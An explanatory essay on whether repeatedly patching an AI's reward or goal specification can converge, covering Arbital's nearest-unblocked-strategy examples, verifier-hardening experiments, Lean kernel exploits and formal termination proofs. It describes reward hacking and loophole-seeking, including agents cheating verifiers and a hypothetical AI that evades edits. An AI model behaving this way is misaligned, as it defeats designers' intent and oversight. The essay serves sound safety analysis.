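# Whether Repeatedly Patching an AI's Goal Specification Can Converge

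## What does it mean to patch an AI's goal, and for the patching to converge?

Designers steer an AI system by giving it a criterion to satisfy, which may be a reward function that assigns points to its actions, a program that scores its work, or a written set of rules. This criterion, called the goal specification or objective, stands in for the intended goal, which is what the designers want, but captures it only in part. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing automatic tests stands in for working code.

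An optimizer then searches for behaviour that scores highly. It may be a planning program, a training process that adjusts a neural network over many trials, or an AI agent working through a task. All the behaviours it can consider make up its option space. Sometimes it finds a behaviour that scores well but that the designers find unacceptable. Such a behaviour is a loophole, and using one to earn a high score instead of doing the task is reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose reward rises as visible clutter falls, which could lead it to hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

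The obvious response is to patch the specification, which means changing it so that it no longer rewards exploiting the loophole. The designers then run the optimizer again, look at what it does, and patch again if they have to. They want to know whether this loop ever reaches a specification that they no longer need to change.

### An AI told to make people happy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a well-known example. Arbital was an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), most of them by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The example starts with an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined in terms of human brain states.

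At first the AI can do little, and what it does is nice: it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. This encourages its programmers, who give it more computing power. It can now give people heroin, and it starts planning how to. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event that counts as the AI administering heroin. The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to give people cocaine instead. The programmers extend the penalty to the other drugs on the current list of prohibited substances, and the AI starts looking into inventing a drug that isn't on any list.

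After some work, the programmers broaden the ban to cover the AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug. The AI stops turning to new chemicals and plans to build a separate machine that administers the heroin. They extend the ban to machines, and the AI plans to pay people to do it. They extend it to involuntary drugging by anyone, and the AI plans an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalize persuasion as well, and the AI goes back to the landladies' garbage. The patches seem to have worked. The AI keeps growing until nobody can edit it against its will, and then it discovers that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

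The first patch in this story covers one substance, while the later ones cover whole categories of action. The later patches therefore have higher patch coverage, meaning the share of the remaining loopholes that one patch closes. Even so, the programmers see the same harmless behaviour at the beginning, when the specification has no patches, and near the end, when it has many. In both cases, they cannot infer anything from this behaviour about options that the AI has not reached yet.

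Arbital's scenario is an easy one for the programmers because the AI doesn't hide its plans or resist edits until the last step. The page acknowledges that the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and letting them correct it.

### The loop in symbols

Call the objective in round i of the loop Uᵢ. The optimizer settles on the attainable behaviour that scores highest under it, Xᵢ, and the designers object to Xᵢ. They write a penalty Pᵢ, say −100 for every behaviour in some category around Xᵢ and 0 for everything else, and add it to the objective:

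Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

The patch doesn't change the score of any behaviour outside the category, so those behaviours keep their ranking relative to one another. If the penalty is large enough, the new optimum is the best-scoring behaviour that the category fails to cover. This behaviour is likely to resemble Xᵢ, because Xᵢ scored well for a reason, such as flooding the brain with pleasure, and other behaviours that share the reason tend to score nearly as well. Stuart Armstrong makes the same point in the blog post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, arguing that the AI was attempting the banned behaviour because of its high value, so there are probably other high-value behaviours close by. The nearest unblocked strategy is the behaviour most like the forbidden one that the prohibition does not cover.

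In Arbital's version, the AI's behaviour seems acceptable after each patch until its option space next expands. Then the bad neighbour, Xᵢ₊₁, appears and requires a new penalty, Pᵢ₊₁.

There is no reason for the neighbour to be milder than the original. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes an agent that floods the workplace because its score rises with the amount of water in a cauldron. If the designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds helper machines without exceeding the limit, and the helpers flood the workplace. The flooding came from the rule that more water is better, which the patch left in place.

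Real patches can change which actions are possible as well as how actions are scored, and they may then open new loopholes, so a long list of patches doesn't prove progress. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some tonnage back as fuel ships. Eurisko's methods led to using warships as the fuel ships, which could then swap places with damaged ships at the front. The tournament directors changed the rules for 1982 to slow the swap down. By Lenat's account, which a reader quotes under Armstrong's post, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One allowed a ship to sink itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

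### When the problem should recur

Arbital does not predict this pattern for every system that somebody patches. The page gives three preconditions.

The system has to choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search that can find a similar behaviour X′ when X is blocked, because X′ meets the same criterion that favoured X.

The domain has to be rich. The Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain* defines a domain as rich if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and if people cannot easily rule events out using what they know of how the domain works. Noughts and crosses on paper is not rich, because a designer can check every square. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* counts chess between two people in a room as rich, because it includes options such as bribing the referees.

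Finally, the designers must lack an exact way to identify what is valuable in the domain. Designers of a chess program have one, because the rules define which final positions count as wins. Nobody has one for happiness because, according to Arbital, human values are too complex for a short description.

If one of these is missing, the argument for endless recurrence no longer applies, though the patching may still be tedious.

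The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of this in a comment under the page, but doubted that anyone would build such a system. Christiano thought that maximizing X minus some ad hoc penalties was so plainly doomed that reasonable people would work on other designs. That may yet prove right for advanced AI, but people already run the loop on today's systems. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes repeated manual correction of reward functions as something that humans often do, and automates it. The method collects preferences between the trained system's behaviour and that of a reference system, and corrects the reward only where it was wrongly high. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves a learned reward model as it is and lowers the reward locally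 around verified faults, so each patch is almost literally a Pᵢ. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary attacked written grading criteria again after their first patch, and found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

### What "converge" can mean

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, run a patching loop on verifiers, the programs that check an agent's work and assign its score. They repeat attack and repair "until convergence" or until the budget runs out. Convergence here means that the attacking agent finds no further exploit within the attempts it gets. This is a perfectly sensible stopping rule, but it is the weakest of at least three things that the word could mean:

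- The present searcher finds no more loopholes.
- The present option space contains no unacceptable optimum, whether or not anyone has searched all of it.
- The optimum stays acceptable as the option space grows.

A small example pulls them apart. Armstrong's post has a cleaning robot that rushes its job and knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and so on through the colours. Give the robot four routes through a shop, with invented scores for speed:

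| Route | What it breaks | Original score | After a −100 patch for white vases | After another for blue vases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the edge | Nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Through the middle | A white vase | 10 | −90 | −90 |
| Behind the counter | A blue vase | 9 | 9 | −91 |
| Over the shelves (needs a longer arm) | A red vase | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Suppose the robot has tried only the edge and the middle. After the patch for white vases, the edge is the better of the two, and the search finds no problem. But the route behind the counter is also available and scores 9 against the edge's 8, so a more thorough search would choose it. The option space still has a bad optimum, even though the search didn't find it.

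Next, the designers discover the counter route and patch that too. The edge is now the best of the robot's three routes, and further searching won't change that. Then the shop's owner fits a longer arm, which lets the robot go over the shelves. That route scores 11, so the robot takes it and breaks a red vase. The specification is the same as the day before, and only the option space has changed.

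Something close to the untried route has happened in practice. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on KernelBench, a set of tasks in which agents write fast programs for graphics chips. One agent attacked the verifier and another patched it. In one version, where the attacker could not read the verifier's code, the loop stopped at its second round with the verifier rated robust. The researchers then gave a stronger model hints drawn from public reports of exploits. Its attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that passed the verifier without doing the task, was 52%, compared with 62% with no patches. The stronger model accounts for some of that success, but about half of the attempts to use publicly reported exploits still worked after the loop had stopped.

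For the growing option space there is a semi-formal statement in Arbital's *Context disaster*. Let V measure how good an outcome is by the designers' own standards, with 0 for never running the AI at all. Let U be the AI's objective, Π₁ the narrow option space it has now and Π₂ the wider one it will have later. Leaving out the probabilities, the result goes bad with growth when

V(the best option in Π₁ according to U) > 0, but V(the best option in Π₂ according to U) < 0.

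U is the same on both sides. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* uses an inequality of the same form for a different mistake, with Π₁ as the options the programmer has thought of and Π₂ as the options the AI will search. As with the route behind the counter, the bad option already exists, but the programmers haven't looked at it.

Growth in capability is a particular reason to expect trouble, because a patch may block one expression of a tendency without changing the tendency itself. Arbital's *Patch resistance* predicts that whatever designers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. This forecast rests on the argument above, and the robot example shows how it could fail. A single patch against breaking any vase would have kept working when the robot got the longer arm. The page also says that a patch-resistant problem may still be solvable.

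### Leaving honest work possible

A designer can easily get all three kinds of convergence at once by penalizing everything. A robot that loses 100 points for leaving its dock will never break a vase, with or without a longer arm, but it will also never clean the shop.

The same degenerate case appears in the mathematics. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies (ways of behaving), if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

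J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the total rewards that each function is expected to give. In words, a change of behaviour that looks like an improvement by one function is a loss by the other. A reward function that gives every policy the same score never counts anything as an improvement, so nobody can hack it, whatever the designers want. It also gives the optimizer no reason to do the task.

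So a good end point must also let acceptable ways of doing the task score well. In the happiness story, for example, once the programmers have banned involuntary drugging by anyone, they must adjust the banned category so that the AI does not try to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals.

Zhong and colleagues accidentally made their verifier too strict. Their full KernelBench run reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but it also reduced the legitimate pass rate, the share of honest attempts by the model Gemini 3.1 Pro that the verifier accepted, from 98% to 0%. To save effort, the researchers had tested each patch only against a stored reference solution. That solution never used the standard method for submitting custom code, so nobody noticed when the patches blocked it. A further repair relaxed two of the defences and restored the legitimate pass rate to 98%. The attack success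 rate stayed at 0%, so the extra strictness had added no protection that the test could detect.

Meeting this condition fully is harder than avoiding the extreme case. On Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, the same team accepted a patch only after an agent had solved the task honestly. The legitimate pass rate still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, because a patch that accepts one honest solution may reject others. On one debugging task, a new test that caught faked results also rejected the ordinary alternative of adding a regularization term, a common technique in statistics.

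Zeng and colleagues later used a stricter set of checks: a review of each patch, a replay of stored honest solutions, and a fresh attempt by an agent that had seen none of them. Honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 on their Terminal Bench tasks passed 91.2% of the time with the checks and 71.2% without them. Dropping the checks made the verifier somewhat harder to cheat, but this gain was smaller than the drop in honest passes. Attackers who could read the verifier's code succeeded 63.1% of the time with the checks and 57.5% without them.

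## Why does patching end when the options can be listed?

Suppose an AI has a fixed, finite list of options, and its objective gives each one a different score. Let A be the highest-scoring acceptable option, and let b be the number of unacceptable options that score higher than A. Only these b options can cause trouble, because the optimizer would choose A over any option that scores lower.

In each round the optimizer picks the top option. If the designers find it acceptable, it must be A, and the loop ends. Otherwise it is one of the b bad ones, and the designers patch the objective so that this option falls below A. As long as the patch leaves A's score unchanged and doesn't lift any bad option above A, b goes down by at least one. So the number of patches is at most the starting value of b.

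If 40 of 1,000 options rank above A (b = 40), the designers need at most 40 patches. If each patch removes eight of those options, they need five. The 959 options below A may include hundreds of bad ones, but the designers don't have to find them, because none can rank first while A is available.

The bound holds only if no patch removes A. Suppose the tenth patch is too broad and removes A as well as its target. The next acceptable option is 342nd on the original list, behind another 300 bad options. Without the mistake, the designers would have needed at most 30 more patches. Now they may need 330, for the 30 bad options left from the original forty and the 300 that ranked below A. If A was the only acceptable option, the loop will still end when the options run out, but it can't end on an acceptable one.

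A patch that creates new loopholes also breaks the proof, since b can then rise. The rule changes against Eurisko's fleets seem to have created such loopholes. The proof also assumes that the optimizer always finds the real top option and that the designers recognize a bad one. In the KernelBench experiment, the loop stopped early because the attacker had missed exploits that still worked.

### Finding a program by counterexample

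Computer scientists use a similar loop to write programs automatically. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a learner proposes a program and an oracle checks it against a formal specification of what the program should do. The oracle either accepts the program or returns a counterexample, a case the program gets wrong. The learner then proposes another program that fits all the examples so far. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) describes this as iterative repair.

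In their example, the program has to output 1 for points inside a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions, and 0 for points outside it. The learner isn't given these bounds and has to choose among all possible rectangles. On a small grid of whole numbers from −10 to 10 there are 53,361 of them, counting those only one point wide. If the learner is told that the centre belongs inside, it can always propose the largest rectangle that fits the information it has. It starts with the whole grid. The oracle returns the point (0, 2), which should have been outside, so the learner lowers the top edge to 1. Three more counterexamples, (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), move the other three edges inward in the same way, and the fifth proposal is right. It took so few rounds because each counterexample ruled out many rectangles.

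The loop would have ended even with less helpful counterexamples, because each one rules out at least the program the learner has just proposed. If there are n candidates and one of them is correct, the learner can be wrong at most n − 1 times. Jha and Seshia (2015) make this argument for finite classes of programs in general in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*. The guarantee does not hold when the class is infinite.

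When this argument is applied to an AI's goal, the program corresponds to the goal specification and the formal specification corresponds to the intended goal. The argument counts candidate specifications rather than behaviours, so designers choosing among 500 reward functions need at most 499 corrections, even if the AI could do infinitely many things. But at least one of the 500 has to be acceptable, and the designers need something to serve as the oracle. CEGIS has a formal specification to check against, which the programmers in the happiness story lacked.

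A guarantee that patching will end may also be of little practical use, because the process can take too long. A specification with 40 on/off settings has about 1.1 trillion versions. If each counterexample rules out only one version and each round takes a second, patching could take nearly 35,000 years. It would take 40 rounds if each counterexample ruled out half of the remaining versions.

Some classes of candidate specifications require many examples, however well someone chooses them. Suppose that at most one of a million actions could be forbidden, and that in fact none is. Each example of a permitted action rules out only the candidate that forbids it, so even an ideal teacher has to show all million. Jha and Seshia use a measure of this kind, the teaching dimension, as a lower bound on the number of examples that CEGIS needs. In the worst classes, it reaches n − 1, where n is the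 number of candidates.

In other classes a few well-chosen counterexamples would be enough, but finding them can be hard. Jha and Seshia prove that solving a finite synthesis problem with the minimum number of queries is NP-hard. Computer scientists generally believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, which is to find the fewest sets in a collection of overlapping sets that together include every element. Each element stands for a wrong program, and each set stands for the wrong programs that one counterexample rules out, so finding the fewest counterexamples solves the original problem. A loop with badly chosen counterexamples still finishes, but it takes longer than necessary.

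### Noughts and crosses, and chess

Arbital's two games show when a designer needs a list of the options. Noughts and crosses on paper is small enough to list, since nine squares with three possible contents each give at most 19,683 boards, many of which can't occur in play. If the designer penalizes playing in the centre, they can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works almost like the centre while escaping the penalty.

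Chess has far too many positions for anyone to list in practice, and people can't reliably tell which moves are winning. But since the rules define a win, a designer can reward winning and let the program work out the moves, without writing a patch against each kind of bad play.

If a test of success matches exactly what the designers want, b in the earlier proof is zero from the start. When every option that passes the test scores 1 and every option that fails scores 0, no unacceptable option can outrank an acceptable one, even if the list is infinite.

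The program may still play badly because it is poor at finding good moves. Arbital describes a hypothetical early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge. If its designers forbid that, it may well start throwing the queen onto the left edge. The objective here is fine but the search is poor, so the designers should improve the search.

The definition of a win is also exact only for what happens on the board. LessWrong's *Logical game* distinguishes real chess from logical chess, in which the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules are its laws of physics. In real chess, somebody can rearrange the pieces while the opponent is looking away. A designer could catch that by checking a reliable record of the moves as well as the final position, but a game that a bribed opponent loses on purpose would still pass.

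### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a better test, because bribing someone cannot make an invalid proof valid. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software normally does the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, a widely used system, a fairly small program called the kernel makes the final check of each proof.

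Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses Lean to score AI systems on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The AI may submit any proof of a conjecture or its negation, so there are infinitely many possible submissions, but the benchmark doesn't need a list of bad arguments to reject the wrong ones. A tool called Comparator checks that a submission proves the identical statement, relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and passes the kernel in a clean environment. An AI could try to cheat by assuming the result as a new axiom, but Comparator rejects any axiom outside those three, so nobody has to anticipate which one the AI would choose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures within the benchmark's budget and three more in further attempts.

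This moves the patching from the list of bad proofs to the checker. Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox that isolates the submission, and any of these can have bugs.

In July 2026 the kernel had a serious bug. Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid, because it exploited a gap in the kernel's checks, as Lean's creator, de Moura, recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem would follow. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

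The exploit worked even through Comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). It also got past a week-old copy of nanoda, an independently written checker, through a second, unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. Using two checkers was still sensible because the false proof needed a separate flaw in each, but it only helped people who kept both up to date.

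Six days before the Collatz fix, the developers repaired a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records. After the Collatz fix, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to derive a contradiction, which the developers fixed in August. One of those repairs missed a copy of the same faulty check elsewhere in the code, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists a further patch for it.

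Until October, this looked like the ordinary patching loop, with a capable searcher and no obvious end. Then the developers turned to proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new kernel that Claude models wrote under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The Claude models also proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction if that set theory is consistent. The proof covers the whole class of programming mistakes in the kernel, including those nobody has found. It was possible because the developers could state exactly what a sound kernel is.

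The proof doesn't cover the compiler and other software that con-leche runs on. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in the underlying software would now probably have to occur in two unrelated compilers to go unnoticed. The process is slightly circular, since the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, but the trusted part is much smaller and easier to examine than it was in July.

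When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians checked it with the new kernel, con-leche, as Breitner describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. So the summer's bugs are good evidence of what deliberate attackers can find, but weaker evidence that AI systems will cheat this way in ordinary mathematical work.

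### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect proof-checking kernel will accept a valid proof of a statement that nobody meant to prove. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It lists human error in the statement among the risks that remain after the strictest check.

The mathematician Terence Tao ran into this in January 2026, in a project on the prime number theorem. An AI coding assistant had translated an inequality into Lean, and the AI system AlphaProof quickly proved it. But the translation used whole-number division, which rounds 3/2 down to 1, so the term n^(3/2) had become n. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) attributes the mistake to not reviewing the translation carefully enough. After a contributor pointed out the error, Tao approved a correction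 that removed the proof and left the intended inequality unproved.

The Lean statement was the goal specification, and AlphaProof satisfied it without doing the intended task. There is no sign that it was looking for a loophole. Tao remarks that a human might have noticed that the result was suspiciously easy. He expected the error to surface anyway when the inequality was needed elsewhere in the project. That check depends on the final theorems being stated correctly, because no later step would expose a mistake in them.

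In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately put such a mistake into a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This version tested the sum with a kind of subtraction that gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. The primes 3 and 3 therefore passed the test for 20, because 6 − 20 counted as 0, and likewise for every even number from 6 up. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof because the statement as written was true, so adding more kernels would not have helped.

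How much this matters depends on how much someone has to read. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general is harder than any problem a computer can solve. It also reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to its written proof. Such a mismatch leaves the written argument unchecked, but the formal theorem stands as long as its statement is faithful to the intended claim. To check that, a person must read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof, which may be much longer.

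This checking was manageable for the Erdős benchmark. Fifty of the statements came from a public library, and Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, reviewed the 18 that software had translated. Elsewhere, checking has lagged behind the proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends a series of tests for AI-written Lean code. OpenAI had released 722 papers the month before, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and nobody had yet run the tests on them systematically.

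Careful reading can also reveal that the original question was unclear. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an Erdős problem about a set's "density", a word with several technical meanings. An AI agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading remains open. Lean can check both results, but mathematicians have to decide which reading should count as the problem.

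## Can patching end when the options cannot be listed?

For a finite list, the limit on the number of patches came from counting the bad options that outrank the best acceptable one. If there are infinitely many of these, the count gives no limit. But one patch can remove infinitely many options. A cleaning robot could break a vase at any of infinitely many speeds, and a single penalty for breaking vases covers them all. So whether patching ends depends on how much each patch removes relative to how much there is to remove.

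### Patches of a minimum size

Suppose d numbers between 0 and 1, such as a robot's speed and the force of its grip, describe each behaviour. The behaviours then fill a d-dimensional cube, which is a square when d is 2. Dividing each side into ten gives 10ᵈ cells of side 0.1. Whenever the designers object to the optimum, they penalize everything in its cell. No cell needs a second patch, so they need at most 100 patches when d is 2 and ten billion when d is 10. At one patch a second, ten billion patches would take about 317 years.

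This is a worst case. If the bad options that outrank the best acceptable one all lie in 30 cells, 30 patches are enough in any number of dimensions. The designers could also use bigger cells, such as cells with sides of 0.5, which would leave only 1,024 cells when d is 10. But a bigger cell is more likely to contain acceptable options as well as bad ones.

The space also has to be bounded. If the robot's speed could be any number, patches of width 0.1 might keep pushing the optimum to higher speeds forever.

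### Patches that keep shrinking

Without a minimum size, the loop can fail even in a small space. For example, the options could be the points on a line that starts at 0. The objective gives higher scores to points closer to 0, but only points from 1 onwards are acceptable.

The optimum starts at 0. The designers' first patch covers everything from 0 up to 1/2, so the optimum moves to 1/2. Their second patch is half as wide and moves the optimum to 3/4, and the third moves it to 7/8. After n patches the optimum is at 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Each patch works as intended and opens no new loophole, but no finite number of patches brings the optimum to 1.

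Patching can succeed even when each patch is narrower than the last. If the widths were 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, they would add up to 13/12, and the third patch would move the optimum past 1. Halving the width each time fails because any finite number of the widths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on adds up to less than 1.

The designers can stop the halving loop after ten patches if a point within 0.001 of the boundary is good enough. This tolerance only helps if options near the boundary are nearly acceptable. If everything below 1 is equally disastrous, the optimum at 0.999 is no better than the one at 0, although the small movements between rounds might look like convergence.

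### Three ways to make synthesis finish

Program synthesis by counterexample (CEGIS) has the same difficulty, since it is not guaranteed to end when the class of candidate programs is infinite. Jha and Seshia analyzed mathematically whether better counterexamples would help, comparing which classes of programs a learner can eventually get right with different kinds of counterexample. A learner with unlimited memory gains no new classes by always receiving the smallest counterexample, and it can learn strictly fewer classes if each counterexample has to be smaller than some correct example it has already seen. For a learner with limited memory, the same restriction loses some classes and gains others.

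In *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis*, Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015) looked for conditions that do guarantee an end. In their version of the loop, a teacher replaces the oracle and must be honest, meaning that its counterexamples never rule out an acceptable candidate. They prove that if the class contains an acceptable candidate, the loop converges, but perhaps only after infinitely many rounds. The halving example converges in this weak sense because its infinitely many patches together cover everything below 1, which leaves the optimum at 1.

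Löding and colleagues give three ways to guarantee that the process ends after finitely many steps. The simplest is to restrict the candidates to a finite class, which also guarantees that CEGIS ends.

Another method is to order the candidates so that only finitely many are at or below any given one. The learner always proposes the lowest candidate that fits the teacher's feedback so far. If T is an acceptable candidate, an honest teacher never rules it out, so the learner never proposes anything above T. The learner also never repeats a proposal, so it must reach an acceptable candidate after finitely many rounds. Löding and colleagues call this an Occam learner because the order usually runs from simple to complex, but their proof works for any order of this kind.

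Suppose, for example, that the learner has to find an interval of whole numbers, and the right answer is "0 and above". A careless learner could propose 0 to 1, be told that 2 belongs too, propose 0 to 2, and continue forever, even though each proposal fits everything it has been told so far. The paper's ordering puts the interval of all whole numbers first and ranks the others by their largest finite endpoint, ignoring minus signs. "0 and above" therefore comes near the start, and the learner reaches it by its third proposal.

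Designers who penalize breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones are like the careless learner. If they instead rewrote the specification each time as the shortest text that fits all their objections so far, they would probably arrive at "don't break vases" soon. Written specifications always satisfy the ordering condition, because there are only finitely many texts up to any given length. So this loop would end if an acceptable specification can be written down and the designers can recognize a bad one. But that guarantee alone is nearly useless in practice, because with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10³⁴⁰ texts of 200 characters.

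The last recipe uses more of the information in the counterexamples. The learner first proposes the empty interval. If this is wrong, the teacher has to name a number that belongs, say 5. From then on, the learner proposes the largest interval that fits the counterexamples so far. If the teacher replies that a million is too high, the upper end drops from infinity to 999,999. It can drop at most 999,994 more times before it reaches 5. The lower end is limited in the same way, so the loop must finish, although nobody can tell how many rounds it will take until they see the counterexamples. Without the 5, the upper end could keep dropping forever, through 0, −1, −2 and so on.

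Löding and colleagues extend this method to boxes in any number of dimensions. They knew of no existing synthesis program that used it.

### Adding the worst case to the list

Engineers run a similar loop when a design has to work under infinitely many conditions. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) gives the example of 40 antennas that should suppress signals from unwanted directions. Each antenna may be slightly out of place, and every possible arrangement adds a rule the design must satisfy.

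Their method starts with the best design for the intended positions. It then searches for the arrangement in which this design breaks a rule by the most, adds that arrangement to a list, and finds the best design for everything on the list. It repeats these steps with each new design until the worst violation is no bigger than a chosen tolerance, V.

The proof that it stops is short. Suppose a design breaks a rule by more than V. That rule goes on the list, so every later design obeys it. Suppose also that moving a design by a distance of 1 changes any rule's value by at most G. Then every later design must be more than V/G away from the one that broke the rule. So any two rejected designs are more than V/G apart, and only finitely many points can be that far apart in a bounded region. If a design consists of n numbers and all the candidates lie in a ball of radius R, the number of rejected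 designs is at most

(2RG/V + 1)ⁿ.

(The published formula lacks the 2, because the proof confuses a ball's radius with its diameter. This doesn't affect the conclusion that the loop ends.)

Here V/G acts as a minimum patch size, and the number of dimensions is again in the exponent. With R and G equal to 1 and V equal to 0.1, the bound is 441 rounds for two dimensions and about 17 trillion for ten. But the antenna problem, with 40 weights to choose, took only 20 rounds at a tolerance of 0.0001. The bound allows for each new rule excluding only a small ball around the last design, but real rules often exclude much more.

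The added rules also made the antennas perform worse when every antenna was in its intended place. The strongest response in an unwanted direction rose from about 0.0026 in the original design to 0.205 in the robust one. The robust design performed nearly as well when the antennas moved, whereas the original was extremely sensitive to their positions.

The proof needs a bounded space, rules without sudden jumps, and a search that always finds the worst violation. It doesn't need the problem to be convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys in which a search can get stuck), though convexity makes each round of optimization manageable. An AI's options may involve sudden jumps, since a tiny change to a program can turn a harmless command into a destructive one. Always finding the worst violation is also hard. Mutapcic and Boyd warn that an approximate search can underestimate the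 violation and stop the loop too early, as happened on KernelBench.

Tolerating a slightly lower score can be enough to make the loop end. According to *A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (2011), methods that keep a growing finite list of this kind do not, in a finite number of rounds, reach a design that obeys every rule. Like the halving loop, they can approach the boundary from the side that breaks the rules. The paper's adapted method sets a target score, then either finds a fully compliant design that meets it or proves that there is none. Under mild assumptions, it finishes in finitely many steps. Repeating it with different targets gives a compliant design whose score is close to the best possible.

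### Rewards that nobody can hack

A well-known theorem by Skalse and colleagues seems to rule out most of this. They call two reward functions hackable if a change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. They prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, two reward functions that are unhackable on that set must rank all its policies identically, or at least one of them must give every policy in it the same value. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy close enough to it, such as all those that differ by tiny changes in the probability of each action.

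This is because a policy's expected reward depends on how often it takes each action in each state, and for every reward function there is a direction of change in these frequencies that raises expected reward fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. Functions that have the same direction everywhere rank the policies the same way.

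So a useful reward that never misjudges any such change has to match the intended ranking exactly. But a patching loop only needs the highest-scoring policy to be acceptable. In the vase shop, for example, the edge scores 8 after the two patches, while the middle and the counter, where the robot breaks a vase, score −90 and −91. Suppose the designers value a trip at 1 if nothing breaks and at 0 if a vase breaks.

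Suppose the robot can also choose its route at random. If it goes round the edge half the time and behind the counter half the time, its expected score is −41.5. If it instead goes round the edge 49.9% of the time and through the middle 50.1% of the time, its expected score rises to about −41.1, but the robot breaks one more vase per thousand trips. The patched reward is therefore hackable. However, the robot still scores highest by going round the edge every time, which is what the designers want.

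The theorem is still a useful warning about optimizers that stop before they reach the optimum. During training, a system passes through many intermediate policies, and its score can rise while its behaviour gets worse. Training may then stop at a policy that behaves badly, even though the optimum would have been fine.

The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies, although the original theorem omitted a condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies it. Each policy can be represented as a point in space whose coordinates are how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. If these points do not all lie on one line, every reward function has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently and doesn't give them all the same value. If they do, any other reward function can only keep the order, reverse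 it or give every policy the same value, so no such partner exists.

The proof gradually changes the original reward into its opposite and stops when two policies first tie. At that point the new reward no longer ranks one of them above the other, but it hasn't reversed any ranking. This shows that an unhackable reward exists, but not that a patching loop will find it.

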